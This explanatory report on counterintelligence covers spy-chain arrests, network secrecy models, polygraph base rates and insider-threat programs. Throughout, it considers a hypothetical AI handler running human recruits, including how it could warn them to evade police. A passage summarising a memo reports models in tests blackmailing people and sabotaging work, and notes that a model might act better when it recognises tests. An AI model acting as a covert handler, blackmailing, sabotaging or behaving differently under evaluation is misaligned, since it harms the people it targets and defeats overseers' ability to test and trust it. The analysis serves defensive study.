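The police could also pose as the AI. Someone who has never seen or heard an employer would struggle to tell whether a message from a new account was fake, and the police could copy the style and details of earlier messages from a seized phone. The five who know about the AI might then talk about past jobs as freely as the Myerses did. The twenty-five would confirm only that they had done some work and been paid for it. If one of them accepted a plainly criminal task from the false employer, that would be evidence that he was willing to do that task, but it wouldn't show what he had knowingly done for the AI.

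## How one arrest leads to the rest of a network

Investigators who decide not to turn a captured source can still use the arrest to find other members of the network. The captured person or their belongings may provide a lead to somebody else, such as a name, a face in a photograph, a payment or a number in a phone. A file at headquarters can list a whole network, but prisoners can usually give away only the people they dealt with. Investigators who rely on prisoners therefore have to go from one person to the next and hope that each of them talks.

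### From Klaus Fuchs to the Rosenbergs

The best-known chain of arrests began with Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Decrypted Soviet telegrams led investigators to him, but they could not use the telegrams in court. Spartacus Educational's *The Trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg* quotes the authorised history of MI5, which concludes that there would have been no case against Fuchs if he had not confessed. He confessed on 24 January 1950.

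*The Brother* (2002), Ehrman's review of a book by the journalist Sam Roberts, describes what followed. Fuchs told his interrogators about a courier he knew only as "Raymond", whom he had met in New York, Boston and New Mexico. It took the FBI until May to identify Raymond as Harry Gold, a Philadelphia chemist it had already questioned in 1947 during another spying inquiry. Gold at first denied knowing Fuchs, but Fuchs recognised him on film.

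After confessing to his meetings with Fuchs, Gold admitted that he had also paid a soldier in Albuquerque $500 in June 1945 for a sketch and several pages of notes. He could not tell the FBI who the soldier was, but on 15 June 1950 he recognised him in a photograph of David Greenglass, a former machinist at Los Alamos.

The two men had met as strangers. According to a contemporary report in Time, Greenglass had one half of a torn Jell-O box top and Gold brought the other. The matching halves let them trust each other without giving their names, but Gold could still remember Greenglass's face. The more serious mistake was sending Gold, who was also Fuchs's courier, to meet Greenglass. If a different courier had gone to Albuquerque, Gold could not have led the FBI to Greenglass.

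FBI agents questioned Greenglass within hours. When they told him what Gold had admitted, he confessed and said that his brother-in-law, an engineer named Julius Rosenberg, had invited him to spy. Greenglass's wife, Ruth, had passed on the invitation. Agents interviewed Rosenberg the next day. The FBI had needed about four months to get from Fuchs to Gold, because Fuchs knew Gold only by a cover name. Greenglass led them to Rosenberg faster because he was naming a relative.

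Three men had to talk for the FBI to reach Rosenberg this way. If each had been as likely to keep quiet as to talk, the chance of all three talking would have been one in eight.

#### The deal with Greenglass

In June, the FBI watched Rosenberg instead of arresting him, while it waited for Greenglass to make a deal and give more details. NSA's *A Highly Controversial Case of Espionage* (2018) explains that the Justice Department pressured Greenglass by threatening to arrest Ruth too, which would have left nobody to look after their children. Officials did not tell him that decrypted telegrams described errands she had run for the KGB.

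Prosecutors never charged Ruth, and David served ten years of a fifteen-year sentence, according to Infoplease's *Julius and Ethel Rosenberg*. Gold's confession had been just as important, but he received a thirty-year sentence and stayed in prison until 1966.

#### Where the confessions stopped

The FBI arrested Julius Rosenberg on 17 July. On 11 August it arrested his wife, Ethel, who was Greenglass's sister, partly to get Julius to confess. Both maintained their innocence and named nobody.

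The FBI got round their silence by investigating Julius's college friends. Greenglass had mentioned one of them, Joel Barr, but by the time agents reached Barr's flat in Paris, he had disappeared. Barr's best friend, Alfred Sarant, crossed into Mexico on 9 August and vanished. Both men had fled to the Soviet Union, where they became important figures in defence electronics. Another of Julius's college friends gave the FBI the name of Morton Sobell, whom Mexican police seized on 16 August and drove to the American border. None of the confessions gave the FBI a case against Theodore Hall.

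Each arrest also warned the people further along the chain. The FBI said that after Fuchs and Gold were in custody, Rosenberg gave Greenglass money and told him to leave the country and report to the Soviet embassy in Czechoslovakia. A photographer later testified that the Rosenbergs had posed for passport pictures in mid-June. The FBI avoided this problem in 2010 by arresting ten Russian spies on the same day, which was possible only because it had already identified them all.

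### How far to believe a cooperating prisoner

FBI files released from 1975 onwards showed that Greenglass had changed his story. He first denied any espionage contact with Julius. Then he said he had given Julius atomic secrets, but Ethel had not been there. At the trial in March 1951, he and Ruth both testified that Ethel had typed his notes, a claim he had first made ten days before the trial. The jury convicted the Rosenbergs, and the government executed them on 19 June 1953.

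Decades later Greenglass told Roberts that he did not remember who had done the typing, but thought it was Ruth. He said he had supported her story because "My wife is more important to me than my sister."

Much of what he had told the FBI was nevertheless true. The Soviet telegrams, which the American government released in 1995, confirmed that Julius was a spy and supported Gold's and Greenglass's main accounts. Ehrman cites the historian Ronald Radosh and the writer Joyce Milton, who concluded that Ethel knew of her husband's spying and supported it, but was not deeply involved. Greenglass was therefore fairly reliable about who belonged to the network, but not about what his sister had done. Investigators should be especially wary of details that a witness adds late, when a deal depends on them.

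Errors also build up along a chain. Suppose each prisoner who confesses names the next member correctly nine times out of ten. The chance that three confessions in a row are all correct is then about 73 per cent. Investigators need separate evidence for every link, such as a payment or a travel record, not just for the last one.

### Link analysis and a measure of secrecy

In link analysis, investigators draw each person as a point and each known contact as a line, then look for people who connect the others. The simplest method counts each person's direct contacts. *Using Social Network Analysis to Combat Organized Crime* describes another method, which also counts indirect routes but gives longer ones less weight. On a chart of the 1950 case, Gold would have only a few lines, yet he would be the only connection between Fuchs and Greenglass.

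In *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009) asked which pattern of links best balances a network's secrecy against its efficiency. In the simplest version of their model, investigators catch one member, with every member equally likely to be caught, and the capture exposes everyone directly linked to that person.

Someone with *d* links therefore exposes *d* + 1 people, counting themselves. In a network of *n* members and *m* links, each link belongs to two people, so the average share of the network left unexposed is:

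(*n*² − *n* − 2*m*) / *n*²

In a star network of ten people, one person in the centre knows the other nine, who know only that person. There are nine links, so the formula gives (100 − 10 − 18)/100, or 0.72. Catching the person in the centre exposes all ten, but catching anyone else exposes only two. A ring of ten people, each of whom knows two neighbours, has ten links and scores 0.70. If all ten know each other, there are 45 links and the score is 0.

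A network with no links would score best on this measure alone, but its members could not work together. The model therefore multiplies secrecy by a score for how quickly information can travel. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) defines one such score as the number of pairs of members divided by the total number of steps in the shortest routes between all pairs. In the star, nine pairs are one step apart and the other 36 are two steps apart, so the score is 45/81, or 0.56.

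| Ten people | Links | Share left unexposed | Speed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 9 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Ring | 10 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Everybody linked | 45 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The star does best here because the calculation assumes that investigators discover every contact of the person they catch. If they discover each contact only with probability *p*, 2*m* in the formula becomes 2*pm*. *Terrorist Network* (2013) restates the result that the star is best when *p* is above one half, and a network in which everybody is linked to everybody else is best when *p* is below one half. For ten people and a *p* of 0.2, the fully linked network scores 0.72 and the star 0.48. When *p* is exactly one half, both score 0.45.

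It is also unrealistic to assume that all members are equally likely to be caught, since a person who deals with everyone has more opportunities to be noticed. When central members are more likely to be caught in the model, small connected cells do better than a star-shaped network.

A larger weakness is that the formula counts only the direct contacts of the person caught, whereas the FBI went beyond Fuchs's direct contact to others in the network. Ten people in a line have nine links, as do ten people in a star, so both networks score 0.72. But in a star, investigators who catch an outer member can find everyone in two steps if the person in the centre talks, fewer than in a line.

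### Recruits directed by message

The closest human precedent for an AI handler is a person abroad who directs recruits through a messaging app. Orlin Roussev's Bulgarian group partly fits that description. *'Russian spies' accused of posing as journalists* (Brown, Hamilton and Bakht, 2023) reported that MI5 was understood to have passed intelligence to the police, so the case seems to have started with an MI5 lead rather than a chance arrest. Police raided several addresses on 8 February 2023.

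The Guardian reported that the breakthrough was finding 78,747 messages between Roussev and Jan Marsalek, which Roussev had forgotten to delete. Detectives went through more than 200,000 messages in all to work out what each member had done, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Group of six convicted of spying for Russia jailed*.

Roussev himself did not help investigators. As late as October 2024 he maintained that some of the work was for an Israeli client involved with Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and some for Serbian and Kazakh intelligence. His guilty plea the following month amounted to admitting that this was untrue. In *R v Roussev and others*, Hilliard (2025) cut his sentence from 13 years to 10 years and 8 months because the plea had shortened the trial and others had then pleaded guilty too. Unlike Greenglass, he did not earn the reduction by testifying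 against anyone.

Police knew who Marsalek was, but he was still a fugitive when the group went to prison, as DW reported. Besides working by message, members of the group met a Russian undercover team in Montenegro, and Biser Dzhambazov handed a laptop to a Russian agent in Istanbul.

#### The Leyton warehouse fire

A fire in east London is a closer parallel. Late on 20 March 2024, men set fire to two warehouse units in Leyton that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine, causing about £1.3 million of damage. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had used the messaging app Telegram to commission the attack through Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer in Leicestershire.

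Earl found Jake Reeves online, Reeves recruited his friend Nii Mensah, and Mensah invited Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena. The Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025) records that only Earl knew at the time why the warehouse was a target. Reeves later learnt who was behind the work and agreed to do more.

Local police first treated the fire as an ordinary crime. Counter-terrorism detectives took over after officers learnt that somebody had also burnt a Madrid warehouse belonging to the same company, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Group convicted after Russian-ordered arson attack in London*. The men had left plenty of evidence at the scene, and the Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation* lists security and traffic cameras, a car registered to its driver and a knife with Rose's DNA on it.

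Detectives arrested Earl first, on 10 April, and took 56 gigabytes of data from his phone. The data contained his conversations with a Wagner account that used the names "Privet Bot" and "Lucky Strike", and showed how he had built the group. It also revealed a plan to attack a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair and kidnap their owner, a critic of the Russian government. Police arrested Reeves and Mensah the following week, and Rose and Asmena on 1 August.

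Police also arrested Ashton Evans, a drug contact of Earl's who had discussed the Mayfair plan with him. Evans had got rid of his phone after Earl's arrest, and Earl had told him to delete messages, so police never recovered much of the two men's correspondence.

Only Earl's phone contained the conversations with the people who had ordered the fire. Mensah did not know before the fire that the work was for Wagner. A count of direct links would still put Mensah at the centre of the six men convicted, because he dealt with four of the others (Earl, Reeves, Rose and Asmena), while Earl dealt with only three.

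The judge remarked that the operation had not exposed any Russian national to discovery or capture. The police had an account name, but their report doesn't mention a person behind it or any other Wagner recruit they found through it. "Privet" is Russian for "hello", and nothing in the judge's remarks indicates that "Bot" meant the account was automated. Earl could hardly have told from the messages alone whether it was.

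#### Israelis recruited by Iran

Israel has many more cases. *Spies among us* (Crissy, 2025) counts 35 serious Iranian espionage cases that authorities had made public by December 2025. Israel's security service, the Shin Bet, reported 25 people indicted during 2025 and 120 incidents thwarted, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

Public accounts often include little about how authorities first noticed these recruits. One group of seven had been in contact with Iran for two years when police caught some of its members watching a senior official and his son. Israel National News' *Bat Yam resident suspected of espionage for Iran* (2026) attributes another case only to a lengthy undercover investigation.

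One indictment shows how a network can grow through friends. The Jerusalem Post's *Six Israelis, including IDF soldier, arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran* reports charges that prosecutors filed against five people in December 2026. According to the indictment, an acquaintance in Ukraine offered a student work watching people suspected of theft or infidelity. The student brought in a soldier, who recruited two more people. They shared group chats with a handler called "Advokat auto", who paid in cryptocurrency. When the soldier asked a woman he knew in Eilat to film a location there, she recognised it as a military base and refused.

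Accounts differ on how much such recruits understand. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* cites a finding by the newspaper Haaretz that most believed they were answering genuine job offers. Their tasks could be as trivial as buying and photographing a packet of cigarettes. But in the December case, one defendant allegedly wrote that a request to photograph an airport was plainly Iranian espionage, and another replied that they should ask for more money.

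Arrests do not seem to have led investigators to many other suspects. An Israeli police officer's unit and the Shin Bet had investigated more than 20 cases with 40 to 50 suspects, according to Fox News' *Fmr Mossad counterterrorism head discusses Israeli intelligence on Iran*. That is about two suspects per case, and a few groups of seven account for many of the suspects. The average may understate how often one arrest led to another, because police who traced a handler's other recruits might have announced them as separate cases. Even so, investigators believed more suspects were still at large.

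Israeli police also cannot arrest handlers in Iran or take their phones, even when they know which ministry runs an account. Recorded Future (2026), a company that sells threat intelligence, judges that Iran's intelligence ministry is almost certainly behind several of the online identities that solicit spying and attacks. Knowing this helps Israel warn people about those accounts.

### A centre that nobody can arrest

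The test network is a star, with an AI at the centre and forty recruits who do not know one another. Police cannot arrest the AI or offer it a shorter sentence for naming the recruits. If an arrested recruit can identify no one else, the other 39, or 97.5 per cent, remain unidentified. But if the recruit's phone leads police to the AI's account, and the account leads them to everyone else, one arrest exposes all forty.

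For this to happen, police must be able to read enough on the phone to identify the account. The company that runs the account must have a record of its other contacts and hand it over. Police must then be able to trace those contacts to real people, not just usernames. Suppose police can read eight phones in ten, the company has an even chance of providing the record, and police can identify 60 per cent of the contacts. One arrest would then lead to about nine of the other 39 recruits on average.

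Arresting more recruits helps little if they all dealt with the same account. With three arrests, police are almost certain to have at least one readable phone, but the average number of other recruits they identify rises only to about eleven of the remaining 37, because they still need one company to provide the account's record. If the company were certain to provide it, a single arrest would lead to about nineteen others. The Leyton detectives had a readable phone and an account name, but nothing beyond the account.

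Recruits who bring in their friends create links that police can follow without any company's help. Suppose the AI had recruited only eight people, and each had brought in four friends. By arresting one person, police could expose a group of five through ordinary questioning, as in London and Israel, but the other 35 would remain undiscovered. The test network has no such groups, because the AI found every recruit itself.

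An AI could notice that a recruit had stopped answering and warn the other 39 within minutes, whereas Rosenberg had to talk to Greenglass and persuade him to flee. But the 25 who think they have an ordinary employer would find an order to destroy their phones very odd, and some might go to the police. A warning would also not remove records that a company had already stored.

If investigators did get hold of the AI, they could ask it for names. They would have to check its answers as carefully as Greenglass's testimony, because a language model may give the answers the questioner seems to want.

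## Vetting, polygraphs and insider-threat programs

Screening starts without a suspect. An employer or security service checks everyone in a group, usually everyone with access to secrets, hoping to find the few who are spying. This works only if spies differ measurably from innocent people.

### What each check measures

Before giving people access to secrets, the American government investigates them for a security clearance. Investigators compare what applicants have written on a form with police, credit and employment records, and often interview people who know them. This can reveal past conduct, such as debts, crimes and undisclosed foreign ties, but not spying that hasn't started. Aldrich Ames had worked at the CIA for about two decades before he began spying for the Soviet Union.

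The government used to repeat the investigation every few years, but it has almost entirely replaced the repeats with continuous vetting, in which computers keep checking arrest, financial and other records and alert security staff to anything new. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the change, estimates in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* that continuous vetting identifies problem behaviour three years earlier for people in high-risk positions and seven years earlier for those in moderate-risk ones.

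Agencies also monitor their classified computer networks. Software records which files people open, search for, copy, print or change, and security staff look for activity that doesn't fit a person's job.

A polygraph, or lie detector, records breathing with rubber tubes around the chest and abdomen, sweat with metal plates on the fingers, and the activity of the heart and blood vessels with a cuff (Congressional Research Service, 2003). An examiner compares the reactions to different questions and infers whether the person is lying, but an honest person who is afraid of being disbelieved may react the same way as a liar. After a crime, the examiner can ask about a particular event, but screening questions have to be general, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information, and an employee may not be sure what counts.

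### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The usefulness of a screening test depends heavily on the base rate, or how common spies are among the people tested. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of scientists, considers an imaginary workforce of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumes a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than the committee expected of any real polygraph. An index of 0.90 means that if one spy and one innocent employee take the test, the spy gets the more suspicious result nine times out of ten, not that 90 per cent of all results are right.

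Examiners still have to decide how strong a reaction counts as failing. The committee calculated the results for a strict threshold and a lenient one:

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Spies among those who fail | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |

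With the strict threshold, investigators would have to pick out eight spies from 1,606 people. With the lenient one, they would have only 41 people to investigate, but eight of the ten spies would pass. The lenient test would classify more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but a test that passed everybody would do better, at 99.9 per cent.

The false alarms outnumber the spies because there are 999 innocent employees for every spy. At the strict threshold, a spy is five times as likely to fail as an innocent person (80 per cent against 16 per cent). Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 999 by five gives odds of about 1 to 200 that someone who fails is a spy. When police use the same test on criminal suspects, those who fail are much more likely to be guilty. If half the suspects are guilty, the starting odds are 1 to 1, and multiplying by five gives 5 to 1, so about 83 per cent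 of those who fail are guilty.

A screening test would have to be extremely accurate to overcome this. A test that catches eight of the ten spies could flag no more than eight of the 9,990 innocent employees, or about one in 1,250, for spies to make up at least half of those flagged. The strict test flags one in six innocent employees. Doctors who screen for rare diseases can often follow a positive result with a more accurate test, but the National Research Council noted that no such test exists for spies. It recommended that, if agencies use the polygraph at all, they treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

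Real screening is probably less accurate than the table suggests. The committee based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies, all of which tested people about specific incidents. Most used mock crimes, in which the participants had little to lose. The committee concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents detect lies much more often than chance would, but far from perfectly, and that the results don't justify using the polygraph for screening.

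Agencies also seemed to be using lenient thresholds. The National Research Council cites a Defense Department report in which only 290 of 8,784 people, about 3 per cent, reacted significantly or disclosed something of substance. After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, the FBI tested about 700 of its staff, and fewer than 1 per cent had unresolved results. The council's committee thought most serious spies would pass tests run this way. At the table's lenient threshold, a spy has a 20 per cent chance of failing each test. If Hanssen had taken three tests and the results were independent, he would have had about an even chance of passing all three.

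### Ames, Montes and Nicholson

Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, while he was spying for Moscow. *CIA Officials Are Criticized in Report on Ames Spy Case* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reported that the CIA's inspector general criticised the polygraph office for passing him despite some signs of deception. Ana Montes also passed at least once, according to her lawyer. *Cuban spy passed polygraph at least once* (Johnson, 2002) reported that the government still planned to use the polygraph to check her honesty when it questioned her about her spying.

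Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who spied for Russia's SVR, did not pass his polygraph tests. He took two in October 1995 as part of a routine security update. A computer program scored them and gave a 0.97 probability of deception on questions about hidden involvement and unauthorised contact with a foreign intelligence service. The probability was 0.88 on a third test in December, and the examiner thought Nicholson was trying to manipulate it.

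Nicholson's first score, 0.97, was a good reason to look further but far from proof that he was a spy. If the program assumed that half the people tested were lying, the score means his results were about 32 times as likely if he was lying as if he was telling the truth. In a workforce with one spy per 1,000 employees, evidence of that strength gives a probability of only about 3 per cent that he was a spy.

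Investigators then compared his travel with his finances and found that unexplained deposits and payments followed his twice-yearly trips abroad. On 30 June 1994, the day after his last reported meeting with an SVR officer in Kuala Lumpur, someone had wired $12,000 to his savings account. In June 1996 a surveillance team in Singapore saw him get into a car with Russian embassy plates. An audit the next month found that he had been searching CIA databases for material on Russia and Chechnya. An SVR officer had told the FBI in March that Moscow was collecting information worldwide on Chechnya.

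The FBI arrested Nicholson on 16 November 1996, thirteen months after the first test, and he later pleaded guilty. The bank records and the meeting in Singapore were far better evidence than the polygraph, but the failed tests had given investigators a reason to look for such evidence.

### The case for the polygraph

Defenders of the polygraph rely most on what people admit during a test. In *CIA and the Polygraph*, Sullivan (2017), a CIA examiner from 1968 to 1999, describes an employee who admitted in 1977 that she had passed classified information to a foreign intelligence officer. She was the first person to confess to espionage during a CIA test. In 1985 Sharon Scranage confessed to spying for Ghana after five days of testing and interrogation. When Sullivan joined, his future chief told him that the CIA turned down 8 per cent of applicants who took the test, and that 92 per cent of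 these rejections, or about one in fourteen of all applicants tested, were because of information the test had produced.

The intelligence agencies' security committee, SECOM, made the same argument in a report on cases where the polygraph had produced otherwise unavailable information. The report does not address whether the polygraph is scientifically reliable.

A polygraph can produce confessions even if it is unreliable, because the person only has to believe that it works. Investigators can then check what the person admits. But a list of confessions doesn't show how many spies passed without confessing, or how many people would have confessed in an ordinary interview. An admission also may not end the danger. In 1983 the CIA fired Edward Lee Howard after he admitted drug use and crimes during a polygraph test, and he later defected to the Soviet Union.

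The evidence for deterrence is weaker. Sullivan writes that many employees told him they had avoided misconduct because they knew they would face a polygraph. The National Research Council also thought the test probably deterred some people, but noted a striking lack of scientific evidence about what produces this effect.

Belief in the polygraph can also do harm. Committee members found that many counterintelligence officials considered anyone who passed to be cleared, which could lead them to relax other precautions. After Ames's arrest, CIA examiners went to the other extreme. Sullivan recalls a manager ordering every subject back for more testing, however good the results. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved cases, and some officers were in effect suspended for years. HSToday, citing a summary by the Justice Department's inspector general, reported that unresolved employee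 tests at the FBI took an average of 357 days to settle. During such a delay, an innocent employee remains under suspicion and a real spy may still have access to secrets.

The policy remained unsettled after the National Research Council's report. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) listed options ranging from expanding the department's program to abolishing screening.

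### Insider-threat programs since 2011

In 2010 the soldier Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of classified documents. The next year President Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set up insider-threat programs, which combine computer monitoring with personnel records and reports from colleagues.

Monitoring has helped investigators identify a leaker once a leak comes to light. In 2017 a news website asked the government about a secret National Security Agency report it had obtained. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report, and one of them, Reality Winner, had email contact with the website. Investigators had a lead and only six people to check, so the base rate was hardly a problem.

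Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, was posting classified documents to an online chat group when superiors warned him in September 2022 about taking notes on classified intelligence. They warned him again in October about his interest in it. In January 2023 a colleague saw him reading material unrelated to his job, but Teixeira kept his access. The FBI arrested him that April, after the documents had spread across the internet.

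According to CBS News, the Air Force inspector general found that members of Teixeira's unit had failed to act properly on at least four security incidents. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people. Teixeira's supervisors didn't know about the posts, but they knew enough to restrict his access. He had no foreign handler, so his case is weak evidence of how well such programs find recruited sources. But it does show that better software would be of limited use to a unit that ignores its own members' reports.

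Nathan Laatsch, whom a tip exposed, worked in an insider-threat program himself.

Clearance checks also miss people who have no clearance. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, studied 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, including leaks and illegal exports, from 1947 to 2015. She found that the share without clearances had grown. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 68 per cent received no payment, compared with 44 per cent of Fischer's earlier cases.

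The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in 2025 that agencies had only partly carried out the vetting reforms. It also reported, citing the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reforms, that all national security staff were in continuous vetting. In early 2026 the council lowered its own rating for managing risk from "Fair" to "Poor" because adoption was too slow. It kept that rating the next quarter, citing delays in improving continuous vetting. In April 2026 GAO reported that the defence agency responsible for inspecting contractors' sites was carrying out fewer than 40 per cent of the required inspections.

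Alerts awaiting investigation also rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. ExecutiveGov reports that about 948,000 contractors' employees are in continuous vetting, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled, which implies a total of about 3.8 million. At the council's average of 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred people, that many people would produce about 43,000 alerts a quarter, very few of which can concern spies. The council's published measures cover speed, enrolment and alerts, but not how many spies the checks have found.

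### Screening an AI's recruits

Agencies screen only people they employ or clear, so they would never check a member of the test network who worked as a courier or a shop assistant. If all forty recruits were instead among 40,000 government employees, the base rate would be one in 1,000, as in the National Research Council's example.

The usual polygraph questions would work poorly on them, because the five who know they work for an AI could truthfully deny any contact with a foreign intelligence service. An examiner could ask about following instructions from an AI system, but many loyal employees who use such systems at work would also have to answer yes. A better question would be whether the person had given protected information to any unauthorised person or system. But the twenty-five who believe they have an ordinary employer might not think the question applied to them, and they would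 not knowingly be hiding anything.

Even with a good question, only the fifteen who know or suspect something have a reason to react differently from innocent employees. At the strict threshold's rates, twelve of them would fail, as would four of the other twenty-five and nearly 6,400 people outside the network. At the lenient threshold, three of the fifteen and about 156 people outside the network would fail, and probably none of the twenty-five would.

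Continuous vetting would find little, because a weekly payment of $50 doesn't produce an arrest record or bad debt. But many agencies require employees to declare outside work. A recruit who thinks the job is genuine might declare it, which would give security staff a company to check.

Monitoring what people copy or change would still apply, because it doesn't depend on who gave the instructions or what the recruit believes. If a recruit copies a database for a supposed consultancy, the network records the copying, and a recruit who thinks the work is legitimate has little reason to disguise it. But false alarms remain a problem. Software that wrongly flags one employee in 1,000 each day would produce 40 false alarms a day in a workforce of 40,000, or 10,000 in a 250-day working year. Employees' AI assistants could trigger more by opening hundreds of files in a few minutes for an ordinary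 task.

### AI models as insiders

Some researchers want insider-risk rules to cover AI models as well as people. The memo *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that American agencies have put models on classified networks. In tests, models have tried to report their users to outsiders, blackmail people and sabotage work, though the memo cautions that they won't necessarily do so in real use. Apollo Research, which published the memo with the AI Policy Network, notes that most existing rules define an insider as "a person" or "personnel". The memo recommends testing models in realistic conditions, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that limit the harm if a model gets past both.

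Finding an AI's human recruits is a different problem, because restricting the files a model can open would not stop it from persuading an employee to open them. The memo's proposals would help more if the handler were a model the agency itself had deployed, because monitoring would then cover the model's messages to staff.

Screening works differently on models than on people, although Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. A workforce of ten thousand may include ten spies, but ten thousand copies of one model with the same instructions probably have much the same tendencies, so the base rate could be close to zero or close to 100 per cent. Testers can also put a copy through thousands of situations, far more than an employee would accept, but the results would mislead them if the model recognised the tests and behaved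 better during them.

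## Insiders recruited inside companies

Private companies also have secrets worth stealing, and most of their employees never go through a security clearance. Herbig treats economic espionage as a separate type of spying, with its own laws and usually its own investigators. American law defines it as stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. A trade secret is valuable information, such as a manufacturing process, that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Ordinary trade-secret theft doesn't have to involve a foreign government. The thief only has to intend to benefit someone other than the owner and know that the theft will harm the owner. Criminals also bribe staff for information that may not be a trade secret, such as customers' addresses.

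A company can expose such an insider only if it has recorded what its employees did, somebody notices the theft, and the company is willing to go to the police. It can search its own network without a warrant, so it may learn of a theft long before the government does. But only the police can search an employee's home or get a court order for bank records. The company may prefer to keep quiet, because customers and investors would learn about the lapse at a trial.

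The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described a theft by Xiaorong You, a chemist at Eastman. The company fired her the day after she copied its files, and staff went home with her to collect a USB drive. Eastman reported her to the FBI only later. Over the next few months she prepared to start a company in China and flew there twice before agents questioned her at an airport in September 2018.

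### A trap for a Chinese intelligence officer

Xu Yanjun's job at China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service, was to obtain foreign aviation technology. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Xu* (2024) explains that from 2013 he and his colleagues invited foreign experts to give paid talks in China. Chinese engineers met Xu beforehand to learn which technology he was after, and afterwards judged the value of what he had obtained.

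In March 2017 a man who claimed to run a Nanjing university's exchange office contacted David Zheng on LinkedIn. Zheng was a GE Aviation engineer in Ohio who specialised in composite fan blades. He accepted an invitation to give a talk without telling GE, and downloaded five of its training documents without permission before he left. After the talk he received $3,500, which he understood came from a science association official called "Qu Hui", an alias used by Xu.

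The FBI will not say how it first learnt of Xu. SpyCast's *Tricked and Extradited* (2026), an interview with the FBI agent Bradley Hull, mentions that officials found Zheng carrying thousands of dollars in cash on his way home. Agents interviewed him that November, and Hull recalls that he took nearly eight hours to confess. Zheng then agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him.

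The FBI had also used a search warrant to get years of Xu's phone backups from Apple. Xu had kept a diary of whom he met, what he paid them and how much he disliked his boss. Hull's team therefore planned for Zheng to complain about a difficult boss, and wrote him a script in English and Mandarin with replies for each way the conversation might go.

GE helped with the bait. When Xu asked for design information in January 2018, Zheng emailed him a two-page company document labeled as proprietary, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. A fake document would have been riskier because Xu had engineers who could check it.

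Xu planned to collect Zheng's work laptop in Amsterdam and return it in Paris a week later. The FBI wanted Xu in Belgium, whose economic espionage law was similar enough to the American one to make extradition easier, so Zheng told him that he could not get to Amsterdam because his boss was taking the team to an Easter brunch. Xu swore at him but agreed to come to Brussels, where FBI staff from the American embassy went to brunch posing as the GE team.

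Belgian police arrested Xu and a colleague on 1 April 2018. Xu was carrying $7,000 in cash. Somebody remotely wiped the colleague's phone soon after the arrest, and Hull thinks the data on it could have led to another line of investigation. The case also exposed Ji Chaoqun, a student in Chicago whom Xu had registered as an overseas agent in 2014 and who later joined the US Army. Xu received a 20-year sentence.

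### Copied files at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres that train its AI models. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. Google logged file transfers, but he copied the text into another program first, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as its chief technology officer, and he founded another company.

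Google noticed only when he uploaded more files on 2 December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no intention of leaving, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing.

Ding resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learnt that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which he had made more than 19 months before. It also checked video of the building's entrance, which showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when he was in China, making it look in the badge log as if he were in the office. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

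Ding's lawyer argued at trial that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's staff rules into criminal law (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft (Justice Department, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*).

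That August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's economic espionage convictions but let his other convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to its government or that Ding meant to give that government the secrets, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reported.

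The remaining counts carried up to ten years each. But Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

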